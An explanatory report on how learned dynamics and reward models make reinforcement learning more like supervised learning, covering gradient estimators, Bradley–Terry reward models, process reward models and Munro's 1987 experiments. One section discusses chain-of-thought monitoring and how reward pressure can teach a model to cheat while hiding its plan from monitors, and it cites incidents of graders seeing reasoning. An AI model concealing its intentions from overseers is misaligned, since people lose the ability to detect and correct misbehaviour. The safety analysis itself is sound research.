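# Learned environment models that turn reinforcement learning into supervised learning

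## What reinforcement learning lacks and a learned model supplies

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from scores for its own attempts, without being shown what it should have done. The review *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) describes it as a weaker form of supervised learning, the method in which every training example comes with its correct output. Since the late 1980s, researchers have tried to narrow the gap by training a second network to predict what an action will lead to. If the predictions are good enough, they can supply some of the information that the scores leave out, and training the network that chooses the actions starts to resemble ordinary supervised learning.

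### An everyday example

In *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, Barto and Dietterich (2004) describe a person with a mobile phone in an area with poor coverage. She walks around, watches the signal indicator and stops where the reception is good enough.

The *state* is the situation in which she has to decide, which includes where she stands and what she can see from there. An *action* is what she does next, such as walking twenty steps uphill. The *reward* is the number she receives after acting, here the signal strength. Her *policy* is the rule that maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each possible action. In the systems this report covers, the policy is the neural network we want to train.

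The *horizon* is the number of steps over which consequences count. With a horizon of one step, only the next reading matters, so a person searching for a stronger signal will stay in a mediocre spot whenever all the neighboring spots are worse. With a horizon of fifty steps, she may do better by crossing a valley with no signal to reach a hilltop on the other side. Over a long horizon, the quantity to maximize is the sum of the rewards along the way, called the return.

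Each reading on the indicator shows only how good her current spot is, not where the best spot is or even which direction it is in.

### Correct answers and scores

In a supervised version of the same task, she would have a set of example places with the best spot marked in each. A policy network could then guess the best spot in each place, and a loss function would measure how far the guess was from the mark. The loss is differentiable, so she could calculate how much it would change if the guess moved slightly in any direction.

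Backpropagation calculates how a small change in each of a neural network's weights would affect the loss. The network is a long chain of simple operations, each with a known derivative. Starting from the loss, the algorithm works backward through the chain, multiplying these derivatives together according to the chain rule. Training then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

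In supervised learning, every output of the network gets its own correction. *A Dual Back-Propagation Scheme for Scalar Reward Learning* (Munro, 1987) contrasts this with reinforcement learning, where an animal or a robot gets a single number for its whole response. If the response consists of twenty joint movements, that number doesn't show which of them were responsible for the result.

### Three difficulties that come apart

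People often say reinforcement learning is hard because there is only a reward. This explanation covers at least three separate problems, and a learned model helps more with some than with others.

One thing reinforcement learning lacks is a derivative of the reward with respect to the action. Backpropagation needs a derivative at every step, and the environment often does not provide a useful one. Sometimes there is no formula to differentiate. The running time of a program, for example, depends on the hardware, so one can measure it but not derive it. In other cases there is a formula, but its derivative is useless. Jaeger and Geiger point out in *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that a step function, such as a score of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so an optimizer cannot use it to decide which way to move or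 how far. In his lecture *World Models and Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020), Yann LeCun called this non-differentiable cost the main problem of reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning also lacks information about untried actions. A reward of 60 could belong to the best action available or to the worst. Barto and Dietterich point out that someone looking for "Adam Smith" in a telephone directory can recognize the name on sight, but a learner looking for the better of two options has to examine both, because "better" depends on the comparison. A derivative would help only partly, since it describes how reward changes near the action tried and can't reveal a higher reward that lies beyond a region of lower ones.

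The last problem is that the data depend on the policy. In ordinary supervised learning, the training examples come from a fixed source, but when a policy acts in an environment, its actions affect its future inputs. Barto and Dietterich illustrate this with a car that learns to steer by copying a human driver. The recordings contain the right steering action for every recorded position, and the loss is differentiable, so the other two problems do not arise. But the copy is never perfect, and eventually the car drifts until its right wheels leave the road. The human driver never got into that position, so the training data contain no examples of how to recover. Even a policy that is right in 99.99% of the recorded states can end in a crash. According to Jaeger and Geiger, the usual remedy is to let the policy collect its own data, so that the training set includes its mistakes and their consequences.

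### When the reward of every action is known

Jaeger and Geiger ran a small experiment that bears on how much of the difference between reinforcement learning and supervised learning comes from untried actions. They treated CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes, as a reinforcement learning problem with a horizon of one. The state is the image, the action is the choice of one of ten labels, and the reward is 1 for the right label and 0 for any other.

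They trained a ResNet50, a common image-recognition network, in two ways. The conventional version minimized cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, which penalizes a low probability on the correct label. The other version used its ten outputs to predict the reward for each label, minimized the squared error of those predictions, and classified each image by picking the label with the highest predicted reward. The only other change in this version was a learning rate ten times larger. Validation accuracy was 95.1% with cross-entropy and 95.4% with regression on the reward.

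I would not rank the methods on a difference of 0.3 percentage points, but it is interesting that they came so close. Jaeger and Geiger warn that the result may not carry over to every classification task, since predicting a reward for each action becomes hard when there are very many actions. They also show that cross-entropy can be interpreted as reinforcement learning. If training raises the probability of each label in proportion to its reward, the wrong labels drop out because their reward is zero, and training raises only the probability of the correct label.

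Little separates supervised learning from reinforcement learning on CIFAR-10 because the label reveals the reward for all ten actions at once. If the network could submit only one guess per image and learn whether it was right, a wrong guess would rule out one label and leave nine. The network would then have to search, even though the images and rewards would be the same. CIFAR-10 also has no policy-dependent data, since the next image does not depend on the last guess.

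### Two ways to estimate a gradient

Training a policy by gradient requires knowing how the average reward changes with the policy's weights. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca et al., 2019) reviews the main methods for this, two of which matter throughout what follows.

Write π(a|s) for the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, r(a) for the reward of that action, ∇ for a gradient and E for an average over the actions that the policy samples. The *score-function gradient*, also known as REINFORCE, is

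E[r(a) ∇ log π(a|s)]

where the gradient is with respect to the policy's weights. In words: sample an action, find the change in the weights that would make it more probable, and scale that change by the reward. The formula follows in two steps. The average reward is the sum of π(a|s) r(a) over all actions, and the weights enter only through π, so its gradient is the sum of r(a) ∇π(a|s). Since ∇π equals π ∇ log π, that sum is itself an average over sampled actions, and one can estimate it by sampling. At no point does the derivation differentiate the reward. Any reward will do as long as one can observe it, and the actions can be discrete choices such as labels or words.

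The *pathwise gradient* takes the other route:

E[∇r(a) ∇a]

Here ∇r(a) is the derivative of the reward with respect to the action, and ∇a is the derivative of the action with respect to the policy's weights. Defining ∇a for a random action requires separating the randomness from the weights. For example, the policy can output a mean μ and a spread σ, and the action is a = μ + σε, with ε drawn from a fixed noise distribution. Once ε is drawn, the action is an ordinary function of the weights and the chain rule applies. This is backpropagation with two more steps, and it requires a reward that is differentiable in the action.

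To see the difference, suppose the phone user chooses a position a along a street, measured in hundreds of meters. Reception is best at 3, and the reward is −(a − 3)². Her policy picks positions around a mean of 0 with a spread of 1, and only the mean can change. She tries position 1 and gets −4, then tries position −1 and gets −16.

| Position tried | Reward | Score-function estimate | Pathwise estimate |
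|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | −4 | 4 |
| −1 | −16 | 16 | 8 |
| Average | −10 | 6 | 6 |

Both averages equal the exact gradient, 6, which moves the mean toward the good spot. But the score-function estimate from position 1 has the wrong sign, because the reward of −4 is negative and that trial alone doesn't show that it is better than the other trial's −16. Barto and Dietterich state the general rule that in supervised learning each example has its own gradient, while in reinforcement learning the gradient depends on the relative rewards of two or more actions. Practitioners reduce this problem by subtracting a baseline from the reward, which leaves the average gradient unchanged. With a baseline of −10, both trials above would give 6. Each pathwise estimate has the right sign on its own, because the slope already measures how the reward changes between neighboring positions. Pathwise estimates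 often vary less from sample to sample, though Mohamed and colleagues stress that no ranking holds for every reward function.

The phone user cannot use the better column because the indicator shows her −4 but not the slope at that point.

### What the model fills in

A learned model can supply an estimate of that slope. An *environment model* is trained to predict the next state or observation after an action, the reward, or both. It is called a *dynamics model* if it predicts the next state or observation, and a *reward model* if it predicts only how good an action or output is. A *critic* predicts the total future reward that follows a state and an action, so with a horizon of one step it predicts the same thing as a reward model. The *true reward* is the score from the real environment, a human judge or an exact checker, not a model's prediction of it. *Direct reinforcement learning*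 is training on sampled true rewards without a learned environment or reward model.

Fitting a model of the environment is supervised learning. Every attempt yields a training example, with the state and action as input and the observed outcome as the correct answer. The model is a neural network, so it is also differentiable. Munro's design already worked this way. One network produced responses, and a second learned to predict the reward from the stimulus and the response. Munro then froze the second network and passed the gradient of its prediction back through it, which gave each output of the first network its own correction.

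A learned model supplies the missing derivative, because its slope replaces the environment's. It can also make predictions for untried actions without carrying them out. Both uses depend on the accuracy of the predictions. The pathwise estimate through a model is a correct gradient of the predicted reward, which can differ greatly from the true reward. In Munro's first experiment, after 20,000 presentations, the predicted reward for two of the four stimuli was 0.829, slightly above the maximum possible true reward of 0.8, while the true reward for the same responses was 0.264. By 100,000 presentations the true reward had risen to 0.507, still far below the prediction.

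Barto and Dietterich wrote that there is, in general, no way to turn a reinforcement learning task into a supervised one, because supervised learning aims to reproduce a function and reinforcement learning aims to find its highest point. I think this is right, but less damaging than it sounds. An optimizer still has to find the fitted function's highest point, so the problem has not become purely supervised. But they also note that a poor overall fit can be very helpful if its peak is in the right place.

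Even with a learned model, the training data still depend on the policy. The environment itself does not change with the policy. A robot arm obeys the same physics under any controller, so in many cases, according to *Learning to Control an Unstable System with Forward Modeling*, one can train the model separately from the controller. But the training examples come from states and actions that have already been visited, and an improving policy moves on to others. *Coverage* is the extent to which the model's training data include the states and actions that the policy will reach. Where coverage is poor, the model still outputs a prediction and a gradient, but little data may support either. Going back to the environment to collect more real data with the new policy can repair this.

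### Three uses of a learned model

One can backpropagate through a learned model to get the gradient of a predicted outcome with respect to the policy's weights. The model can also produce training targets, for instance by scoring many candidate actions so that the policy can be trained to output the best one. Or one can run reinforcement learning inside the model, with predicted outcomes in place of real ones.

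The idea of differentiating through a model was well established by 1991, when Jordan and Rumelhart showed in *Internal World Models and Supervised Learning* how supervised algorithms can work when an unknown system lies between the action and the desired outcome. Target production fits the description in AIhub's *reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data* (2020) of reinforcement learning as a joint search for good data and a good policy, where getting from good data to a good policy is just supervised learning. The reasons for doing reinforcement learning inside a model are mostly practical. Barto and Dietterich give the example of a robot aircraft, which can practise faster, more safely and more cheaply in simulation than in real flights. The usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model stands in for human judges, also belongs in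 this category.

Differentiating through the model and using it to produce targets are the only uses that change how the policy is trained. When reinforcement learning runs inside a model, the policy still samples an action, gets one number for it and adjusts the probability of that action. The numbers are easier to obtain and there can be many more of them, but the policy learns from them in the same way.

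## Inputs and outputs of the learned model, by domain

Using a learned model requires deciding what goes into it and what comes out. This is fairly easy for a robot arm, where the inputs are joint angles and motor commands and the output is the next joint angles. It is much harder for a summary of a news article, because people rarely agree on a score for a summary and nobody has data on how much each word contributed to that score. Designs therefore differ a lot between domains, although they are based on the same few choices.

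### Choices behind every design

One choice is whether the inputs contain everything that determines the reward. Suppose the phone user trains a model to predict the signal from her position alone, and at one spot the signal is 80 at night and 40 at rush hour. If she visits equally often at both times, a model trained with squared error will predict about 60, the average. That error is tolerable as long as where she goes doesn't depend on the time of day. But if she climbs the hill only at night and visits the square only at rush hour, the timing of her visits will bias the model's predictions toward the hill. More data of the same kind won't fix this. She has to add the time to the inputs or vary when she visits each place.

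Designers also choose how much of the output each prediction covers. A single score for a 500-word essay leaves the difficulty Munro described, where one number has to account for many separate movements. Scoring every sentence reduces the problem, and scoring every word would nearly remove it if the scores were accurate. Finer scores are harder to get, though, because few readers could put a value on an individual word, even though most can tell which of two essays is better.

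A prediction is easiest to optimize when it is a single number. A ranking takes less effort from the people who supply the data, and a distribution shows how much the outcome could vary. A written judgement can include reasons, but it has to be converted into a number before it can be used to train a policy.

Finally, the designer may want the slope of the prediction with respect to the action. A neural network provides one if the action can vary smoothly, as a motor torque or the brightness of a pixel can. Words are discrete, so a text reward model has a slope with respect to the vectors that represent words inside the network, but not with respect to the choice of a word. If the model writes its verdict as text, sampling that text is another step that has no slope.

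### Physical control

*Model-based deep reinforcement learning for accelerated learning from flow simulations* (Weiner and Geise, 2024) builds an environment model for controlling fluid flow around cylinders. In such problems, the state is a set of sensor readings, such as pressures, and the action might be to rotate a cylinder or blow air through its surface. If the goal is to reduce drag, the reward is high when drag is low.

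A few sensors don't describe the whole flow, so the network takes in the last several sets of readings along with the action. A short history can show a trend that one set would miss. The network predicts the next set of readings and the reward, and the loss is the mean squared error between these predictions and the flow simulation's results.

With a history of four states, a 200-step run yields 196 training examples that need no manual labeling. To generate a longer rollout, Weiner and Geise feed each prediction back in as the next input. They train several networks on different random subsets of the data and pick one at random for each step, so that the networks' errors partly cancel.

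Squared error works well when each state and action lead to one outcome. It can mislead when they lead to several. A ball balanced on a ridge will roll left or right, and the average of those two outcomes is a ball that stays on the ridge, which never happens. The alternative is a network that outputs a probability distribution over next states, trained to give high likelihood to the outcomes that occurred. The simplest version outputs a mean μ and a spread s for each quantity and, for an observed outcome y, minimizes

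(y − μ)² / 2s² + log s

The first term penalizes errors less when the predicted spread is large, and the second keeps the network from always predicting a large spread. The predicted distribution still has only one peak, so modeling the ball on the ridge requires a distribution with two.

For some tasks, an engineer can write down the reward, so only the dynamics need to be learned. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a simulated walker whose reward combines survival, forward movement and a penalty on control effort. The paper also warns that a badly written reward formula can produce unintended behavior.

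### Scores for text and the Bradley–Terry loss

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The next state is just the text so far plus the new token, so the dynamics are already known and only the reward has to be learned. The usual reward model takes in a prompt and a complete response and outputs a single number. According to the RLHF Book, an online textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers typically build this model by adding a small layer to an existing language model, which turns the network's internal state at the last token into a score.

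Each training example is a comparison in which an annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The annotator gives no scores, so scores have to be learned from the choices. The standard loss for this comes from the Bradley–Terry model of preferences.

The model assumes that every response has a positive strength p, and that the probability of a judge preferring A to B is A's share of their combined strength:

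P(A beats B) = p_A / (p_A + p_B)

A network can output negative numbers, so we write each strength as p = e^r, where r is the network's score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r_A) gives

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Training looks for the weights that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. This is the same as minimizing, over all recorded pairs, the average of

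loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

A score gap of 1 means a predicted preference of 73%.

| Score of A minus score of B | Predicted chance that people prefer A | Loss if the annotator chose A | Loss if the annotator chose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Because annotators compare responses to the same prompt, adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt wouldn't change the loss. A score of 4 on a cooking question and a score of 2 on a legal question therefore don't show that the cooking answer is better.

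The formula also assumes a consistent ordering. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, each score gap is about 1, so the gap between A and C is about 2 and the formula predicts that people prefer A to C 88% of the time. It can't represent a population that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The RLHF Book calls the formula a useful approximation that often works well, which seems about right.

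Several variants use more of the information annotators provide. For Llama 2, Meta's developers subtracted a margin from the gap between the two responses' scores when annotators had rated one response much higher than the other. With a margin of 3, the loss on a correctly ordered pair with a gap of 1 rises from 0.31 to 2.13. They dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements.

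For InstructGPT, OpenAI asked annotators to rank between four and nine responses to a prompt. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairs, and scattering them through the dataset made the reward model overfit because the pairs overlap so much. OpenAI therefore kept all pairs from one prompt in the same batch. A different loss treats the ranking as a whole. It multiplies the probability that the top response beats all the others by the probability that the second beats all those below it, and so on. For three responses scored 2, 1 and 0, the predicted probability of that order is 0.67 × 0.73, or 49%.

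### Scores for reasoning steps

When problems have correct answers, as in mathematics, a reward model can be trained on correctness instead of comparisons. An *outcome reward model* takes in a problem and a solution and predicts whether the final answer is right. In the version that the RLHF Book treats as standard, the network makes this prediction at every token and is trained with a cross-entropy loss, with every token labeled 1 if the final answer was correct and 0 if it was not.

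This produces many predictions from labels that are easy to collect, but the predictions are less fine-grained than they look. If a 200-token solution reaches the right answer despite a mistake, the tokens of the mistake get the label 1 along with the rest.

A *process reward model* scores each step of the reasoning in a solution. Its inputs are the problem and the steps so far, and its output is typically the probability that the latest step is correct or one of three labels (correct, neutral or incorrect). It is trained on solutions whose steps someone has checked.

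*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan et al., 2026) describes a common form of the loss that needs only the position of the first mistake. Suppose the first mistake in a five-step solution is at step 3, and the model gives steps 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 of being correct. The likelihood of the recorded label is 0.9 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.3), or about 0.50, and training raises it. The calculation leaves out steps 4 and 5 because it is unclear what "correct" means for a step that builds on a mistake.

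Some researchers use the same name for a model that predicts whether a partial solution will end in the right answer, which is different from judging whether each step is correct. A valid step can lead to a dead end, and a solution with an incorrect step can still succeed if the policy notices and repairs the mistake. A prediction of eventual success also depends on which policy finishes the solution. This makes it similar to a *value function*, which predicts the remaining reward from a given point and whose targets change as the policy improves.

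Comparing whole solutions requires combining their step scores, and the method used can change which solution ranks higher. For example, suppose one proof has twenty steps that each score 0.95, and another has five steps, four scoring 0.99 and one scoring 0.4. Multiplying the scores gives 0.36 for the long proof and 0.38 for the short one, so the short proof ranks higher despite its dubious step. Using each proof's lowest score instead puts the long proof ahead, with 0.95 against 0.4.

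Checking steps by hand is expensive. An alternative is to complete a solution many times from each step and count how often the answer is right, but that takes a lot of computation and still requires known answers. Gadetsky and colleagues tried to train a process reward model without labels, using solutions from PRM800K, a standard dataset of step-by-step mathematics, and ignoring its labels. For each possible position of the first mistake, they inserted plus signs after the earlier steps and a minus sign after the suspect one. They measured how plausible the position was by the probability an ordinary language model gave to those signs. They scored many solutions together, so that each served as an example for the next, and trained the reward model to find the positions with the highest joint score.

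Their model was up to 15 percentage points more accurate at finding the first mistake in a solution than the same language model judging each solution separately. It was about as good as supervised process reward models at picking the best of several solutions. The joint score can be high simply because every solution in a batch has the same label, so the researchers had to add a correction. The results suggest that a pretrained language model already contains some of the information in step labels.

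### Written judgements and rubrics

A *generative reward model* is a language model that writes its assessment. The RLHF Book reproduces a widely used prompt for such a model, containing a user's question, two answers, and instructions to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail while ignoring the order and length of the answers. The model outputs a short explanation followed by a verdict of A, B or a tie.

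This design needs no training data if an existing language model is good enough, although some developers train models specifically to judge. The written grade is coarse, but the probabilities behind it can give a finer score. For example, if the judge splits its probability equally between a 4 and a 5, the score is 4.5. The RLHF Book reports that generative reward models tend to score lower than conventional ones on tests built for reward models, so the explanation does not guarantee a better verdict.

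A *rubric* splits the judgement into separate criteria. The inputs are the prompt, the response and a list of requirements, and the output is a mark for each requirement. For a question about chest pain, a rubric might give five points for recommending emergency care, two for naming a likely cause and one for avoiding jargon. An answer that meets the first and last requirements scores 6 out of 8, and the developer can see which one it missed. However, the score ignores anything that whoever wrote the rubric left out. If the same answer also recommended a dangerous dose of medication, it would still score 6.

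### Images and robots

For image generation, the reward model takes the text prompt and the image and predicts how much people will like the image. The training data are again choices between two outputs for the same prompt, so the Bradley–Terry loss applies unchanged. The model needs the prompt because a beautiful picture of a horse is a bad response to a request for a bicycle. Pixel values are continuous, unlike words, so the model has a usable gradient with respect to the image.

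In robotics, the reward model often must determine from camera images whether the robot is doing what someone asked. The simplest design outputs 1 if the current state meets the goal and 0 otherwise, but Yu and colleagues point out that this gives the policy no learning signal until it first succeeds. A common alternative is the negative distance between the current state and the goal, measured in the raw state or in a representation learned by a network. Distance in space can be misleading, because a gripper on the wrong side of a glass panel may be five centimeters from the cup but still need thirty movements to grasp it. Some designs therefore estimate the time needed to reach the goal instead.

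Models trained on both images and text let users state the goal in words. According to Yu and colleagues, some systems compute how well an image of the robot's state matches a description of the task and use that similarity as the reward at every step. Others show a vision-language model two images, ask which is closer to the goal, and train a reward model on the answers.

When the model outputs a measure of progress, the training labels can come from recorded demonstrations. For example, frame 40 of a successful 100-frame recording can be labeled "40% complete", and the loss can be squared error. These labels are approximate, because they keep rising even when the demonstrator stops to think.

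A model can also infer a reward from demonstrations without any labels. One version of this method, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, assumes that the expert produces a sequence of actions with probability proportional to e^R, where R is the sequence's total reward. Training looks for the reward function that makes the recorded demonstrations most likely. Under this assumption, the relative probability of two sequences depends on the difference between their rewards exactly as in the Bradley–Terry formula. Yu and colleagues note that the problem has no unique solution without such an assumption, because many rewards can explain the same behavior.

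### Software agents and scientific design

For an agent that works in a web browser or a terminal, the environment model takes the session history and the next action, such as clicking a button or running a command, and predicts the next observation, often as text. Recorded sessions provide the training data, and the loss can be the usual cross-entropy for next-token prediction. This loss weights every token equally, so a forty-word page footer counts for more than a four-word message that the payment failed. Important parts of the state are also hidden. For example, whether an item is in stock depends on a database that the agent cannot inspect, so the model can at best predict the probability.

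A reward model for such an agent takes in the session record and outputs a judgement of the result or of individual steps. The RLHF Book lists Agent-RewardBench and CUARewardBench among recent tests for such models.

In scientific design, the horizon is usually one step. The action is a whole candidate, such as a protein sequence or a molecular structure, and the model predicts a property that a laboratory could measure, for example how tightly the protein binds to its target. Squared error suits measurements made under the same conditions. When measurements come from laboratories with different equipment, a ranking loss may be safer, because the order of results within each laboratory can be informative even if absolute values are not comparable between laboratories. Obtaining the true reward requires a new measurement, which can take weeks.

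| Domain | Input | Output | Training data | Typical loss | Slope with respect to the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical control | Recent states and an action | Next state, reward | Recorded transitions | Squared error or likelihood | Yes, if the action is continuous |
| Text | Prompt and response | One score | Choices between responses | Bradley–Terry | Only through word vectors |
| Reasoning | Problem and steps so far | Probability that each step is correct | Checked steps or first mistakes | Cross-entropy | Only through word vectors |
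| Written judgement | Prompt, one or two responses, criteria | Explanation and verdict | Often none; sometimes example judgements | Next-token cross-entropy, if trained | No, once the verdict is sampled text |
| Images | Prompt and image | One score | Choices between images | Bradley–Terry | Yes, through the pixels |
| Robotics | Video or state and a goal | Progress or success | Demonstrations, goals or comparisons | Squared error, cross-entropy or Bradley–Terry | Only with a model from action to state |
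| Software and web agents | History and action | Next observation, or a judgement of the session | Recorded sessions | Next-token cross-entropy | Only through word vectors |
| Scientific design | Sequence or structure | Measured property | Laboratory measurements | Squared error or ranking loss | For continuous structures; sequences need an approximation |

### Why not mark the bad words directly?

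The standard design for text is indirect. People judge whole responses, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and reinforcement learning then has to assign credit for the predicted judgement to individual tokens. When OpenAI used this method in 2020 to train a model that summarized Reddit posts, a critic asked whether all these steps were necessary.

The critic argued that many human preferences about text are local. Someone who reads "Paris, the capital of Canada" wants "Canada" to be less probable at that point. A language model outputs probabilities for the next token, so an annotator could highlight the offending word, and the developer could train the model to make tokens marked good more likely and tokens marked bad less likely. The critic thought it needlessly complicated to compress the complaint into one score for the whole passage and then use reinforcement learning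 to recover it. The critic added that ordinary next-token training had been enough to make GPT-2 and GPT-3 work, and that reinforcement learning needs more resources and is less stable.

One reply was that the critic's proposal is still reinforcement learning, with the horizon set to one token. This is partly right, since the marks are rewards and each applies to a single action. But the proposal also needs a separate reward for each token, and so different data from OpenAI's. OpenAI's system gave a reward only at the end of the summary, so shortening its horizon to one token would have taught the policy to improve only the last token.

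The more serious difficulty, which the critic partly anticipated, is that some judgements concern the whole text. A summary can leave out the most important fact in an article, a story's ending can fail to follow from its beginning, or an answer can be twice as long as it should be, without any single token being wrong. Even in the Canada example, the annotator has to read beyond the sentence to know which word to mark, because the wrong word is "Canada" in an article about France but "Paris" in an article about Canada.

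A mark also isn't a supervised label, because marking "Canada" as bad doesn't show what should replace it, just as learning that a CIFAR-10 guess is wrong doesn't reveal the right label. This is less of a problem for language models than for an untrained classifier, because they usually give the right word a high probability already, and lowering the probability of "Canada" leaves more for "France". A loss that only pushes bad tokens down can also damage the rest of the model, because the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit and the loss can keep pushing forever.

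A reward model is also more general than marks alone, since each mark applies only to a text that someone has read. The model can score millions of unread responses, though the scores may be wrong.

### What finer-grained reward models have shown

*The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes a method for training coding agents that is probably the closest recent work to the critic's proposal. Each token in the training data has a positive, neutral or negative label, based on human feedback on each step of the agent's behavior. The simplest way to use these labels is ordinary fine-tuning that weights positive tokens more heavily than negative ones, so that the policy imitates them more strongly. *The Verification Horizon* points out that this changes how strongly the policy learns from bad behavior but does not explicitly push the policy away from it.

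The method gets that push from a version of KTO, a loss for training on single good or bad examples instead of pairs. The reward for a stretch of text is the log-ratio of the policy's probabilities to those of a frozen reference model, summed over the stretch. The policy can then learn from the human labels without a separate reward model, which supports the critic's view that one can skip part of the pipeline. But the unit of judgement is a continuous span covering the agent's whole response to one user request, which is much larger than a token.

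Reward models have also tended to use units of intermediate size. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) argues that single tokens carry too little meaning for a model to assign credit to each of them. Its reward model scores a sentence by how much the predicted reward changes from the beginning of the sentence to the end. Another component combines the sentence scores into one score for the response, so the model can be trained on ordinary comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss and needs no finer human labels. It beat a response-level model by a modest 2.7% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models.

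*A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) names the scarcity of token-level labels as a key challenge. Researchers mostly derive these labels from other data. Some have people or models make the smallest edit that would fix a response, and treat the edited tokens as the bad ones. *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (2025) trains a network to assign a log-probability to each token of an answer about an image, so that the sums over whole answers agree with recorded preferences. The token scores are useful for steering the answer as the policy writes it, because the system needs only one pass through the reward model per token and doesn't have to complete several candidate answers first. However, the preferences constrain only the sums, and many ways of dividing a sum among the tokens would fit them, so a good fit doesn't prove that the model gives low scores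 to the right tokens.

*Text2Grad* (2025) starts from written criticism. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, quotes the exact passages that its feedback refers to. A program finds each quotation in the response and converts it into the policy's tokens, which then receive the reward. In every dataset tested, fewer than 2.5% of the quotations failed to match the response. This shows that the feedback refers to text the policy wrote, but not that the criticism was justified.

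These results suggest the critic is half right. Finer feedback does help, and it doesn't always need a separate reward model. But most token scores come from models that divide up a coarser judgement, and few come from people marking words. Where people do provide detailed labels, the useful unit seems to be a step, a sentence or a longer span, roughly the smallest piece of text a reader can judge as right or wrong.

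### What a grader should not receive

Some language models write a *chain of thought*, or intermediate reasoning, before they answer. A developer can decide whether the reward model receives this reasoning along with the answer. Leaving it out can be a safety measure, whereas the omissions discussed so far have looked like defects.

The argument for including the chain of thought is that rewarding only the final answer can reinforce faulty reasoning that happens to reach a correct answer, as Gadetsky and colleagues note. But including it could make the chain of thought less useful for monitoring. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that chains of thought may contain information that training rewards the model for keeping out of its outputs, such as an intent to misbehave. A separate monitoring system can look for such signs and block the action or send it for review.

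If the reward model also receives the chain of thought and penalizes plans to cheat, the policy can raise its score either by not cheating or by cheating without writing down the plan. Both changes earn the same reward, and training may find the second more easily. Keeping the chain of thought out of the reward model's inputs removes the direct pressure to hide such plans, but it doesn't ensure that the written reasoning is complete.

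In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, OpenAI proposes guidelines for the safety documentation it thinks developers should have to produce before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. One guideline, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, is that automated graders should not have access to a model's step-by-step reasoning. This conflicts with some uses of process reward models, which score reasoning steps. A developer can still use one to score the worked solution that a user will see, or to analyze reasoning after training, but using one to reward the chain of thought during training would break the guideline.

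Such a rule has proved hard to follow. OpenAI disclosed in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that graders had received some of its models' chains of thought during training. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it still expects monitorability to degrade under enough pressure. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research, an outside AI safety organization, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

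According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic reported a similar problem in which a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. The error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. An earlier error had exposed far fewer chains of thought in Opus 4.6, and Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have reworked its development process after finding that one.

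## Improving a single decision by the gradient of predicted reward

The most direct way to use a learned model is to adjust the policy's weights along the gradient of the predicted reward. The predicted reward then serves the same purpose as a loss function in supervised learning. When the horizon is one step and the action is continuous, this gradient is enough to train the policy.

### Munro's two networks

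Munro's 1987 design is the oldest clear example. It trains the reward model first, then freezes it and trains the policy on the model's gradient. If the response has two parts, and the slope of the predicted reward is 0.3 for the first and −0.1 for the second, the policy should increase the first and decrease the second, with a correction three times as large for the first.

Munro tested the design on two logical functions. Each stimulus was a pair of values, with −1 for false and 1 for true. One output of the policy had to give the AND of the pair and the other the OR. The reward was at most 0.8 and fell exponentially with the distance between the response and the correct one.

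During the first phase, which Munro called flailing, the responses were random. Learning was too slow when he spread them over the whole range, so he used only the extremes, −1 and 1. The reward model found the peak of the reward function after about 50,000 to 60,000 presentations. Its predictions away from the peak were still rough after 100,000.

The policy then trained on the frozen model, with these results:

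| Stimulus | Predicted reward after 20,000 presentations | True reward after 20,000 | Predicted reward after 100,000 | True reward after 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both false | 0.703 | 0.583 | 0.706 | 0.614 |
| One true, one false (two stimuli) | 0.829 | 0.264 | 0.850 | 0.507 |
| Both true | 0.706 | 0.631 | 0.708 | 0.651 |

On the two mixed stimuli, the predicted reward barely changed between the two measurements, while the true reward nearly doubled. For one of them, the correct response was (−1, 1), and the policy's response moved from about (−0.60, 0.62) to (−0.83, 0.85). The model's gradient therefore pointed in the right direction even though its predictions were far too high. Anyone tracking only the predicted reward would have thought training was almost finished at 20,000 presentations. The same problem occurs in much larger systems.

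Munro attributes the lag to the model's imperfect predictions. The flailing phase probably contributed. It never produced intermediate responses such as −0.6, so the model had no data on the responses the policy passed through.

In a harder version, setting a third input to true reversed the correct answers. Flailing took about 150,000 presentations. After another 300,000, the policy's true rewards were between about 0.3 and 0.76 on seven of the eight stimuli and 0.015 on the other. On that stimulus, the second output was 0.999 instead of −1. The model predicted a low reward for this response, 0.066, but its slope failed to move the output to the other end of the range. Output units of this kind respond very little to corrections near their limits, which may be why the policy got stuck.

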